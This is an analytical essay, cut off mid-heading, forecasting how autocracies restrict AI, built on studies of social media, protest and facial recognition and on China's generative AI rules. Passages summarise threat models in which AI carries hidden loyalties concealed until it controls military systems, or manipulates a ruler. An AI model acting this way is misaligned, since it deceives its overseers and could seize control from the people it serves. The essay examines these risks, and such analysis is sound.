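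The Ottoman case is an awkward test of Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. By the middle of the 15th century, the Ottomans had more firepower than their rivals, and their sultans look like the secure rulers who, under the theory, should have adopted the printing press. But their military lead also gave them less reason to fear falling behind, which would make adoption less likely. Coşgel and colleagues' account suggests that a ruler's overall strength can be misleading. A forecaster should also ask which groups keep the ruler in power and whether the technology would weaken them.

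### Was the fear justified?

Evidence that a technology endangers rulers makes it more plausible that they restricted it out of fear, although their fear could also have been unfounded. Such evidence is hard to get. For example, a city may have many social media users and many protesters because its population is young or discontented, rather than because social media caused the protests.

*Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) gets around this problem using the history of VKontakte (VK), Russia's largest social network. When Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, he first invited students at his university in St. Petersburg, who brought in friends and relatives from their hometowns. Cities that happened to send more students there in Durov's years therefore gained users early and still had more in 2011. The paper uses this chance variation to isolate VK's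 effect, adjusting for the number of students each city sent a few years earlier or later. It assumes that the fluctuations in those numbers were unrelated to local politics.

Of the 625 cities in the study, 133 (21%) had a protest on the first weekend after the fraudulent parliamentary election of December 2011. Having 10% more VK users raised the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points, a large effect relative to that 21%, and raised the number of protesters by 19%. The researchers also checked protests from before VK existed, including those at the end of the Soviet Union, and found that VK use in 2011 did not predict them.

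VK seems to have helped people who were already unhappy to organize. Its effect on protest was stronger in large cities, where organizing is harder, and protests were smaller where users were split between VK and Facebook. VK did not turn people against the government. Cities with more users gave pro-government candidates and parties more votes, and a few weeks before the election their residents were less likely to say they were ready to protest. A ruler who relied on opinion polls would therefore have missed the danger, and China's censors were right to concentrate on collective action.

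Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova later found mistakes in two of their control variables and report, in *Social media and protest participation* (2023), that the results hold after correction. They also warn that the protests surprised the Russian government, so the effect may be smaller where a government is prepared.

In Africa, mobile phones increased protest only during economic downturns, when people had more to complain about and less to lose by taking part. *Liberation Technology* (Manacorda and Tesei, 2019) found this by comparing maps of phone coverage with the locations of protests from 1998 to 2012. GSDRC's *Liberation technology*, a summary of an earlier version, says that phones both informed people and helped them coordinate. A ruler could therefore tolerate phones safely for years and then face more protest because of them in a recession.

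Faster mobile internet may also change what people think of their government. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) combined surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries with data on the spread of 3G networks between 2008 and 2017. On average, approval of the government fell as coverage grew, but only where governments did not censor the internet, and it fell more where they censored traditional media. This differs from the result for VK, possibly because 3G gave people access to the whole internet, while VK was a single network where the average political post was neutral or friendly to the government.

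Comparisons between countries are less consistent. *Modelling temporal dynamics* contrasts two earlier studies of autocracies. One covered more than 130 countries from 1990 to 2013 and linked higher internet use to more protest. The other covered 1,564 cities from 2005 to 2012 and linked heavier internet traffic to less protest. The second result might reflect governments using the network to watch and control people, but the two studies also measured internet access differently.

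Rulers who feared protest were probably right that restrictions could help them. In *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) used experts' ratings to score how much each government filtered, monitored and shut down the internet and social media. When a dictatorship's score rose by one point, slightly more than a typical difference between cases, its chance of facing a protest the next year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points. The average chance was 58%, so most of the risk remained. The earlier finding that censorship barely weakened the link between internet access and protest also suggests that blocking alone does little.

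Evidence that these measures keep rulers in power is weaker. Comparing dictatorships with each other, Frantz and colleagues found that an extra point of digital repression went with a yearly chance of collapse 1.3 percentage points lower, against an average of about 3.7%. This would be a large effect, but it was not statistically significant under other methods. When they followed each dictatorship over time, they found almost no effect. With only 41 collapses between 2001 and 2017, they could easily have missed a real effect.

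Protest has nonetheless become a more common way for dictatorships to end. According to Frantz and colleagues, coups toppled about a third of the dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, and protests toppled 16%. From 2001 to 2017, coups accounted for about 9% and protests for 23%. So a ruler who worried more about protests in 2012 than his predecessor had in 1980 was responding to a real change.

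### Local companies and foreign states

The best evidence for the industrial protection explanation is China's 1999 ban on foreign encryption products. The ban exempted government ministries, and officials relaxed it within months under trade pressure. Such protection long predates computers. According to Coşgel and colleagues, the scribes' guild in Paris delayed the printing press for about 20 years.

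Industrial protection is a poor explanation for China's 2014 block on Instagram, because there was no close Chinese rival to protect. It also cannot explain why Russia's 2012 blacklist included Lurkmore, a humor site written in Russian for Russians.

Fear of a foreign state is easiest to see when a government blocks that state's suppliers but allows other foreign ones. Ukraine's 2017 block on Russian platforms, for example, left Western ones open. A government that wanted to protect local companies would have been less welcoming to Western platforms, and one that wanted to silence its own citizens would have gained little from the block.

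Foreign threats can also encourage a government to adopt a technology, as Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts. They argue that Japan's rulers industrialized quickly after Western powers threatened them. A government that fears foreign states might therefore promote a technology at home while shutting out suppliers from hostile countries. Fear of foreign states fits badly as an explanation when the danger is plainly domestic, as in Uzbekistan after the Andijan shootings.

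### Equipment and imitation

Some governments tolerate a technology only because they cannot control it. Russia's first block on Telegram failed, but its second worked because Russia had better filtering equipment. Governments also used to need many people to watch their citizens. Frantz and colleagues cite an estimate that East Germany had one spy for every 66 citizens. By 2019, more than a dozen authoritarian governments had surveillance technology from the Chinese company Huawei, and several had bought spyware from private Israeli companies.

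Equipment does not explain why capable governments hold back. Frantz and colleagues found that dictatorships had only slightly more capacity for digital repression than democracies but used it much more. Eritrea and Tajikistan repressed more than their equipment would suggest, probably through crude methods such as internet shutdowns.

If a ruler buys filters out of fear and uses them a month later, the fear caused both the purchase and the use. The equipment explanation is more convincing when the tools arrive for a reason other than fear, for example when their price falls sharply or when a system meant for spam turns out to block opposition sites.

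Governments also learn from each other. Kerr says her 2018 research on the former Soviet region showed that internet policies spread among states with similar regimes. Some governments copied each other's laws or technology, while others cooperated or shared their own. The best example is the 2011 summit where Russia and several allies endorsed joint plans against online threats. China has since sponsored seminars that teach foreign officials how to use its technology.

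Imitation is a poor explanation for the timing of many restrictions in the same region. Between 2005 and 2011, Uzbekistan, Belarus and Kazakhstan each tightened control after unrest of their own, so none of them could have been copying Russia's blacklist, which did not exist until 2012. Similar regimes that watched the Arab uprisings on television and bought filters from the same companies would also end up with similar policies without copying each other. Shared trainers, a formal agreement or laws with the same unusual wording would be better evidence of imitation.

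### Predictions that differ

The table shows what a forecaster would expect to see if each explanation were the main one.

| Explanation | What the government restricts | When | What would make it relax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear for survival | Foreign and domestic services that people could use to organize or criticize | Around protests and elections, or before public access | The state gains the power to read or delete content |
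| Industrial protection | Foreign rivals only, including apolitical ones | When a local company is ready to compete | A trade deal, or the local company no longer needs help |
| Fear of foreign states | Suppliers linked to hostile countries, but not those from allies | After a war, sanctions or a spying scandal | Better relations, or local control of the supplier |
| Limited means | Whatever the new tools can block | Soon after the tools arrive | The tools fail or cause too much damage |
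| Imitation | The same targets as in the country it copies | After that country acts, even without unrest at home | The other country drops the policy |

Limits on domestic services are the most useful sign that a regime fears for its survival, but a forecaster has to count limits short of blocking. China never needed to block Weibo because it could make the company delete posts. Someone who counted only blocked services would see a list of foreign companies and wrongly conclude that the aim was purely commercial. If a government also restricts foreign services with little political use, such as payment or accounting software, it is probably protecting local companies or fears that a foreign state could cut off access.

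Russia's recent restrictions on messaging show how to use the table. The state promoted Max, whose Russian owner profits when rivals disappear, so industrial protection fits. Russia is also at war, so fear of foreign states fits. But it reportedly also interfered with BiP, an app from Turkey, which is not an enemy. Max also lets its operator read every message. Both suggest that the government also wanted to control its own citizens. Equipment made the 2026 block work, but Russia had used the same kind of equipment against Twitter in 2021 and left Telegram alone for another four years.

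### How causes combine

Motives and means do different jobs, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of a restriction each one caused. A government needs at least one reason to act and some way of doing it. Let s, d and f be the chances that fear for survival, domestic industry and foreign states would each be enough to persuade the rulers in a given year, and let m be the chance that they have the means. If these are independent, the chance of a restriction is

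m × [1 − (1 − s)(1 − d)(1 − f)]

Suppose s is 20%, d and f are 10% each, and m is 50%. The chance of a restriction is then about 18%. Without any fear for survival it would fall to 9.5%, so this fear adds about 8 points. If it were the only motive, the chance would be 10%. It adds less than 10 points alongside the other motives because in some years the government would have acted for another reason.

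The motives are not independent. A war increases fear of foreign states and can also make rulers more nervous about protest. Weak motives may add up, as when the security services and a local company both lobby for a ban that neither could get alone. Imitation can affect the strength of any motive, because a ruler may learn what to fear from an uprising abroad and buy the tools to respond from a friendly government.

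The formula is most useful when a government acquires new equipment. If m rises from 50% to 100%, the chance of a restriction in the example rises from about 18% to 35%. For a government with only a 5% chance of wanting the restriction, it rises from 2.5% to 5%. The same purchase should therefore change the forecast much more for a government that already had reasons to act.

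## What carries over to AI and what does not

The technologies in the record so far mostly carried messages between people. AI can also write the messages, and a government can use it to do some of the work of police, officials and soldiers. Base rates from the internet therefore fit some of the dangers AI poses to a ruler much better than others.

AI could cause a ruler to lose power in four ways. Citizens can use it to get information the regime forbids, opponents can use it to organize, insiders can use it to seize power, and the AI itself may manipulate the ruler or act against him. Censors have spent thirty years fighting forbidden information and online organizing, so their record is a reasonable guide to how they will treat AI that helps with either. The last two threats belong to what Svolik calls the problem of power-sharing. The record is a poor guide to them because nearly all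 the restrictions in it limited the public, not the ruler's allies.

### Forbidden information

Dubow expected chatbots to trouble autocrats because they compose a new answer each time. In 2026, Truex asked Molly Roberts and Jennifer Pan about this for *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* Both had worked on research that tested what China's censors delete. Roberts thinks AI has so far made censorship easier, because a few companies make the best models and most people use those, much as they once relied on a handful of television channels. A censor can monitor a chatbot as a single source instead of watching the millions of people who write on a social network. China can block ChatGPT and then control the models that remain.

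Censoring a chatbot can annoy people with no interest in politics. Pan was using the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to help relatives plan a visit to the Great Wall when the conversation reached Mao Zedong and the app deleted all of it, including the ticket information she wanted. She says nobody knows how common this is. Both researchers think Chinese models perform very well on most other tasks, so censoring them probably sacrifices little of their economic benefit.

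Roberts also cites evidence that AI can write more persuasively than people. Pan doubts that this will matter much outside experiments, because people have limited attention and every side will have the same tools. As a means of persuasion, AI looks similar enough to the internet that a forecaster can start from the internet's base rates.

### Help with organizing

There is less evidence on organizing. VKontakte increased protest in Russia because people's friends were already on it, whereas a chatbot supplies text and advice but doesn't connect people to their friends. An agent that could run accounts and contact people might be more useful to an organizer, but this is a guess.

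An activist who uses a commercial chatbot to make plans sends those plans to a company's servers. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) warns that this endangers people living under a repressive state. In this respect a chatbot resembles Weibo more than an encrypted messenger, unless it is an open-weight model running on the activist's own computer.

### Coups with fewer people

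Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organization Forethought, start from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse. Advanced AI could remove that check in three ways:

- A leader could replace people with AI systems that obey only him.
- Someone who builds an AI system could give it a secret loyalty, which it would hide until it controlled something important, such as military robots. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of models that conceal their goals.
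- A few people could get exclusive access to AI that is better than any human expert at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

Exclusive access could mean control of a very large number of AI copies. The report uses an estimate that the biggest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ calculations per second by 2030. Nobody knows how much computation a human brain does, and estimates range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ calculations per second. If AI matched the brain's efficiency, the company could run between one million (10²³/10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³/10¹³) copies.

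An autocrat with an army of machines that obeyed only him would no longer depend on his generals. But someone has to build, install and maintain the machines, and until the ruler can check that work himself, that person could have a chance to take control of the army that no general had. I expect such a ruler to buy the technology and limit which of his allies have access to it.

No case yet supports the argument. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the danger required AI far beyond what existed then, and they make no claim about how many people would try. AI has since become much better at finding security flaws, which matters for their scenario of hackers seizing control of military systems. The loyalty scenarios also require governments and armies to hand over important jobs to AI, which may take much longer than developing the technology.

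A ruler's fear of his own staff has some basis in history. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, and insiders removed most of the authoritarian leaders in Svolik's count. But in this century protests have ended more dictatorships than coups have, so a forecaster who thinks mostly about recent protests could underrate that fear.

### The dictator as puppet

In Spotmedia's interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that dictators are especially exposed to their own algorithms. He points out that Roman emperors and Soviet premiers had more to fear from subordinates than from democratic revolutions. An AI with real power would be another subordinate, and one the ruler did not understand. An AI that had learned to manipulate the US president might still face Congress, the courts, state governors and the press, but in a dictatorship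 it would need to manipulate only "a single paranoid individual". Deccan Herald's *Will AI shape our political future?*, a review of Harari's book *Nexus*, adds that a surveillance system strong enough to make resistance impossible could also act against the autocrat.

Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of manipulating any given official. If it has to manipulate only the dictator, it succeeds 20% of the time. If it has to manipulate three officials who decide independently, it succeeds 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the time. Requiring three officials offers less protection if they all take advice from the same model, as they might when a few companies supply everyone.

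Harari also makes autocracies sound simpler than they are. Iran's judiciary banned Telegram over the president's objections, and many dictators set rival security services to watch each other. An AI that controlled the ruler's briefings would still have to get past people with their own sources and a strong interest in exposing it. In the legal theory paper *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) agrees that authoritarian states are vulnerable to AI that escapes the state's control, but says democracies are equally vulnerable. Neither Harari nor Veitch offers data, and both assume that states will give AI a great deal of autonomy, which a suspicious ruler may decline to do.

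A ruler who feared coups or manipulation would mostly make rules about which officials may use AI, and for what. The severity scale does not count rules for the government's own staff, so a forecaster who relied on it alone could miss the clearest signs of this fear. The fear would affect the score only if the ruler also restricted private companies, for example by requiring a license to train a powerful model (level 3).

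### The case that AI strengthens autocrats

Many people expect AI to help dictators more than it endangers them. Truex quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who argues that autocracies can only be as repressive as their enforcers are willing to be, and that AI would remove this limit. Harari agrees that AI could help, because computers could follow everyone. Ceaușescu's secret police could not, even with what Harari puts at about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers.

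The best evidence for this side is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of facial recognition in China. It matches 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of what police and other security agencies bought. One contract, in Heilongjiang province, was for a system covering at least 30 million people.

Police in China's prefectures, the level of government below the province, bought more AI after unrest. When a prefecture's unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), police purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Growing cities might have both more unrest and more money for AI, so the researchers also estimated the effect using only unrest predicted from local weather on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. This estimate was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

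It is harder to show that the purchases worked, because police buy AI where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that favored unrest, and found that it raised unrest less where the police already owned more AI. One standard deviation more AI cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, and AI combined with high-resolution cameras cut it by at least half. Cameras alone did not reduce the effect, and neither did AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools, which makes it less likely that the result simply reflects well-run cities.

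The purchases also had economic benefits. Companies that won a police contract after local unrest had produced 48.6% more software two years later, including products for ordinary businesses, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. In the first section's inequality, facial recognition lowered the perceived risk p′ and raised the gain g, so a ruler has no dilemma about adopting a technology like it.

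The statistical evidence is fairly weak in two of the four versions of the estimate for AI alone. The amount of AI each police force owned was also not random, unlike the weather. The events were local, and Beraja and colleagues say they do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Finally, the study does not cover the risks that arise when the public can use the AI too, as with chatbots, because facial recognition is a tool that the police use on the public.

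### False alarms and missed threats

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI policing forces rulers to choose between two kinds of error. With a low threshold for suspicion, the police harass innocent people and create new grievances, while with a high one they miss real opponents.

The rarity of active opponents makes this worse. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a real threat and a system classifies 99% of people correctly. Among a million people, it finds 99 of the 100 threats and wrongly flags 9,999 others, so only about 1% of those it flags are dangerous. If the system still found 99 threats but wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000, it would produce about 10 false alarms, and roughly nine in ten of the people it flagged would be real threats. The article's claim that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic is therefore too strong. But nobody is likely to predict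 political behavior that accurately when people change their habits to avoid detection.

China's health codes show how errors and abuse can provoke people, but the protests of 2022 are weak evidence about errors in AI because many people were angry about the lockdowns themselves. During the pandemic, an app gave each person a green, yellow or red status that decided whether they could travel. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from protesting about frozen accounts. Protests against pandemic controls broke out in several cities that November, and the government dropped most of the rules in December.

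Iran is a clearer case of cameras failing to prevent protests. The government used AI-equipped street cameras to find women who broke the dress code, but in January 2026 it still faced protests in all 31 provinces, though they might have been larger without the cameras. The government survived by shooting demonstrators, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

The Chinese results are compatible with the Iranian protests. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the police already suspect, which may be enough to discourage small local protests. It is much worse at finding unknown opponents in a whole population, and of limited use once crowds are too large to arrest.

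### Learning from frightened people

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that a ruler who uses AI to find out what the public wants may instead get "a false appearance of consensus". Machine learning improves through feedback, but in an autocracy citizens hide their opinions and officials doctor their figures. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) adds that autocracies have few open critics to point out when such a system is getting worse. Farrell also describes the 2022 essay's arguments as plausible but unproven.

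According to Farrell, the political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this by running a Chinese social media company's real censorship model on 10 million Weibo posts. The model did badly because people already censor themselves, so its training data contained few examples of what it was supposed to catch. Adding more posts from China barely helped, but adding uncensored posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter improved it significantly. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. The failure would matter most in a crisis, when people suddenly say things that weren't in the training data.

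In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law (2026) gives the foreign data less weight because Chinese users rely on puns and coded phrases that seldom appear on Western platforms. Companies therefore still need human reviewers for ambiguous posts. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, draws some hope from this, but his opening example shows how well automatic censorship can work. After a live microphone caught Xi and Putin discussing immortality in September 2025, a WeChat user found that his joke about it never reached his colleague, and simple keyword matching could have blocked it.

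I suspect the data problem is smaller for frontier AI than for the model Yang tested, because developers train frontier models on huge amounts of uncensored foreign text. But better models cannot correct figures that a provincial governor has invented. A ruler who trusts such figures will underestimate the danger until something surprises him, so AI may make restrictions come later, more abruptly, and with more dependence on triggering events.

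### Five differences that change the forecast

Each row of the table gives the effect of one difference on its own, compared with the internet record.

| Difference | Internet and social media | Frontier AI | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Mass use took a decade or more | Over a billion users about four years after ChatGPT appeared | Raises levels 1 and 2 in the early years |
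| Suppliers | Many sites and millions of authors | A few companies make the best models | Raises levels 1 and 2; lowers level 3 for ordinary users |
| Military value | Mostly indirect | Hacking, intelligence and weapons | Raises level 3 for builders; lowers level 4 |
| Cost of abstaining | Slower growth | Slower growth and weaker defenses | Lowers level 4 |
| Control of copies | A state can block a service | Open-weight models run without a network | Raises level 3 slightly; makes level 4 harder |

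Governments may restrict AI faster than they filtered the internet, partly because they already own the filters. Earlier, a 70% chance of filtering over 15 years gave a yearly chance of about 8%. If the same share of governments restricted AI within five years, the yearly chance would be 1 − 0.3^(1/5), or about 21%. The five-year period is an assumption, and rules for agents may take longer.

A government can control what chatbots say more easily when there are few suppliers, so it has less reason to limit who may use them. A chatbot, unlike a social network, is also useful even if none of your friends use it, so a small country that could never build its own Facebook could adapt a Chinese open-weight model and offer it as a national service. It could then block foreign chatbots more easily.

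Rulers seldom refuse weapons. Even the Ottomans, who held back printing, adopted firearms quickly. But a ruler who values AI as a weapon will also care who else has it, and so is more likely to limit private developers and foreign users. Democracies have the same worry, as the American order against Anthropic's models showed in June 2026. A level 3 measure on AI is therefore weaker evidence that a regime fears for its survival than a level 3 measure on the internet.

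No one has measured how much an autocracy would lose by staying out of AI, but changing the numbers in the original example shows how much this could matter. The ruler in that example accepted a risk of up to 12% from adopting. If the gain is 20 instead of 8, and falling behind raises the risk he faces if he refuses from 5% to 10%, he should adopt as long as the risk from adopting stays below (20 + 10)/120, or 25%. The regimes that stay out are likely to be isolated ones that expect little gain from AI, as Cuba and Burma did from the internet.

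Open-weight models make a block less effective, but they don't make governments less likely to impose one. Most people will use whichever app is easiest, and the largest open models need expensive hardware. A government that worries about the few who would run them anyway could license powerful chips or punish people for hosting unapproved models, both of which are level 3. China also has influence over the companies that publish many of the most popular open models, so it can press them before release. Other autocracies can act only once the files are circulating, and a ruler who wanted to refuse AI completely would have to find copies on private computers.

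## What autocracies have done about AI since 2022

As of December 2026, no autocracy that lets its public use the internet seems to have refused AI altogether. China has done the most to control it. Its regulators decide what chatbots may say and block some foreign ones, while other officials promote the industry. This puts China at level 2 on the severity scale. The evidence on other autocracies is much thinner, so their codes are provisional and several are ranges.

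| Country | Measure | Agency | Stated reason | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Interim Measures on generative AI, August 2023 | Cyberspace Administration and six others | Healthy development, national security, citizens' rights | 1 |
| China | Standard GB/T 45654, November 2025 | State Administration for Market Regulation and the standards agency | New cybersecurity risks | 1 |
| China | Rules for humanlike chatbots, July 2026 | Cyberspace Administration and four others | Healthy development, national security, individuals' rights | 1 |
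| China | Block on ChatGPT, measured in spring 2024 | Unclear | Political propaganda | 2 |
| China | Action against resellers of foreign models, May to August 2026 | Police; Ministry of State Security | Data leaks, malware | 2 |
| Russia | No confirmed nationwide measure | – | – | 0–2 |
| Iran | Near-total internet shutdown from February 28, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | 3 while it lasted |
| Vietnam | General AI law, March 2026 | National Assembly | Unclear | 0–1 |
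| Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | No confirmed AI measure | – | – | 0–1 |
| North Korea | Closed domestic network, older than chatbots | Unclear | Unclear | 4 |

### China's 2023 rules

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Chinese regulators published draft rules for generative AI the following April, and in July seven central government agencies issued the final version, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The rules took effect on August 15, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release.

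Companies that offer AI to the public must uphold "Core Socialist Values". They must not generate content that incites people to subvert the state, overturn the socialist system or split the country. If they find illegal content, they must stop producing it, retrain the model and tell the authorities. They must also report anyone who uses the service for illegal activities.

The agencies required security assessments and algorithm filings only for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". That wording closely matches the targets of China's social media censors, who worried most about people acting together. Regime survival should be coded as a motive, because a law's wording is fairly strong evidence of motive and the Cyberspace Administration's role supports the same conclusion. It should not be the only motive coded, because the measures also cover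 discrimination, privacy and trade secrets.

The same document, issued by seven agencies including the economic planning agency, also promotes AI by encouraging work on chips, algorithms and shared computing power. It exempts companies and universities whose AI is not available to the public, so a laboratory can train a model that will discuss anything, as long as the public cannot use it. This exemption keeps the measures at level 1.

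The final version was milder than the draft. The Decoder, a technology news site, relayed reports that the April text would have required a government review of every model and included fines of up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. The July version required a review only for services offered to the public and no longer included that fine. China had also softened its encryption rules in 2000 and its counterterrorism bill in 2015. A forecaster who sees a strict Chinese draft should probably expect a somewhat milder law, though three cases chosen with hindsight cannot show how often this happens.

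The Cyberspace Administration can ask other agencies to take "technical measures" against foreign services that break the rules, which in practice can mean blocking them. The rules on political content therefore provide a legal basis for the block on ChatGPT, but China may still have blocked it to protect its own companies.

In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing was worried AI could threaten Communist Party rule, according to Political Wire's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule* (2025). The passage Political Wire quotes bases this claim partly on China's regulations and purges of online content, so treating the regulations and the article as separate evidence of fear would count some of the same evidence twice.

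### The tests a chatbot has to pass

China's national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), in force since November 1, 2025, sets tests with pass marks for the duty to uphold socialist values. It lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of socialist values, including subversion, harm to the national image, threats to social stability, terrorism and obscenity. Nine concern discrimination, seven the rights of other people, five commercial violations, and two the accuracy and usefulness of answers in fields such as medicine.

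A company prepares by compiling at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates weekly, and at least 2,000 test questions, which it updates monthly. It must reject any source of training data if more than 5% of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy". The remaining data and the finished model then go through these checks:

| What testers check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
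| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

A company can't pass the last test with a chatbot that refuses to discuss China at all, because regulators treat too much refusal as a failure. The questions the chatbot should answer must cover China's political system, history, beliefs and national heroes, among other subjects. Regulators evidently want chatbots to be useful and to give approved answers on politics.

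The 90% mark is an average over all 31 risks, so a model can pass despite a weakness in one area. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 400 on the eight risks to socialist values. A random sample of 1,000 from such a bank would include about 200 of these, and a model could fail half of them and still pass if it got everything else right. The refusal test is stricter, allowing no more than 15 failures in 300, but its questions also cover discrimination. Companies must therefore keep monitoring their chatbots after launch and suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden material.

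The standard also covers models that run on a phone. These must have a built-in keyword filter, and the phone must be able to upload safety logs when it is online or let someone export them locally. These requirements provide some control over AI that works offline, but they don't stop someone from downloading an open-weight model and running it without the filter.

It is unclear how strictly officials apply the standard. Translators at Georgetown University's CSET doubted that China could enforce the standard's tougher parts, because Chinese companies release new models so quickly. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei's cloud business helped draft the standard with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so the companies had a chance to argue for tests they could pass.

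The approval system has not stopped companies from launching products. In July and August 2026, another 124 generative AI services completed their filings, and local regulators registered 133 more applications built on models that had already been through the process (界面新闻's *7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026)). These figures leave out companies that failed or never applied, so they don't give a pass rate.

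### Humanlike chatbots

In April 2026, five Chinese agencies issued rules for chatbots that imitate a personality and offer continuing emotional companionship, which took effect on July 15. As Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains, companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. Companies must also remind users who show signs of addiction that they are talking to a machine, and contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user's life seems to be in danger.

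The political content ban resembles the one from 2023 and adds "historical nihilism", the party's term for accounts of the past it considers hostile. Companies must also submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Fines go up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if someone's life or health is harmed.

Most of these rules protect users from dependence and manipulation, which fear for the regime does not explain well. *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (Economic Information Daily, 2026) lists broad official aims: healthy development, national security, the public interest and individuals' rights. The rules are best coded as consumer protection first and regime survival second. Coding them only by their ban on subversion would overstate how much they reveal about the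 party's fears.

The final text excludes work assistants, question-and-answer services, education and scientific research. An agent that writes software or manages a company's accounts therefore falls outside the rules unless it also offers companionship. Scientific American's *China’s Plans for Humanlike AI Could Set the Tone for Global AI* described the December 2025 draft as covering humanlike "chatbots and agents". The regulators may have narrowed the scope after that draft, or the article may have described it loosely.

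### Resellers of foreign models

Many Chinese programmers want American models for coding and buy access through "relay" services. A relay operator typically collects ChatGPT or Claude accounts, passes customers' requests through a server abroad and charges less than the official price.

In May 2026, a Shanghai operator announced that police had detained him for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to models, according to China Newsweek's *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026). He said he expected to be convicted. Other operators shut down after reading his post. Upstream suppliers began asking for an internet business license, which requires a registered company with at least one million yuan in capital.

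The Ministry of State Security followed on June 8 with a public warning that relays could leak data, pass off weak models as strong ones, install malware, and send personal, commercial or even state secrets abroad (王, *警惕“AI中转站”数据安全风险 防范要点请牢记*, 2026). The ministry acknowledged that relays were cheap and convenient, and advised people to choose licensed ones. It also described a market with both legitimate and unreliable operators, according to *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026).

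The security concerns are at least partly real. Researchers who tested more than 400 relays told China Newsweek that nine had inserted malicious code. That is only about 2%, but one bad relay could harm many customers. Officials did not mention that foreign models can give forbidden political answers, though they may have had this in mind too. The evidence supports classifying the motive as national security, with regime survival marked as unclear.

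By mid-August, ordinary operators were being detained and were deleting their social media accounts overnight, according to 钛媒体's *AI中转站的生死一梦*, an article on the trade's rise and fall. It is unclear whether this was one national operation or a series of local cases, and no reliable count of the arrests is available. The measure is level 2 because it targets unlicensed access to foreign services.

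The trade survived. Researchers had found relay servers in September, though *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (Markovic, 2026) gives their number as 80,000 in its headline and 10,800 in its summary. *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, in The Information, reports that six of about 30 tenants in one Beijing office building were selling access to Claude and similar services. As with VPNs, the authorities seem to be making access riskier without fully stopping it.

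Anthropic is also trying to close the same route. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) says the company stepped up detection after news stories that Ant Group and ByteDance had accessed Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. A Chinese lawyer told China Newsweek that getting around a foreign platform's technical protections can be a crime in China. Chinese police may therefore be helping to enforce Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers.

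### Keeping Chinese models at home

China may also limit overseas access to its best models. Officials discussed this with Alibaba, ByteDance and the startup Z.ai in June and early July 2026, according to three unnamed people quoted in Pakistan Today's *China weighs curbs on overseas AI model access* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. Two of them said the Ministry of Commerce led the meetings and that the limits could cover both closed and open models, perhaps only future ones. One said officials had also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as a national security crime.

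A group of legal experts had proposed a more detailed scheme in May. Basic open-source tools would need only a simple filing, and more advanced ones would need a security review. Developers would have to keep the most sensitive frontier models within China or withhold them from the public. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary, which gives the proposal some standing but does not make it policy.

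The talks get no level on the scale because they had produced no published rule and Chinese companies still release the best open-weight models. If China adopted limits on foreign users, they would be level 3. The motive would probably be national security, since two of the sources said officials feared that the United States could use Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in Chinese software. In April, China had also ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of the AI startup Manus. In both cases China is treating AI as an asset to keep from rivals, much as Washington did when it restricted Anthropic's models in June.

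The talks on AI between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November did not restrict anyone's use of AI, so they do not change China's code. Xi's call for human control could refer to weapons, to machines that escape their operators' control, or to both, so it is weak evidence that he fears AI could turn against the party.

### Russia, Iran and Vietnam

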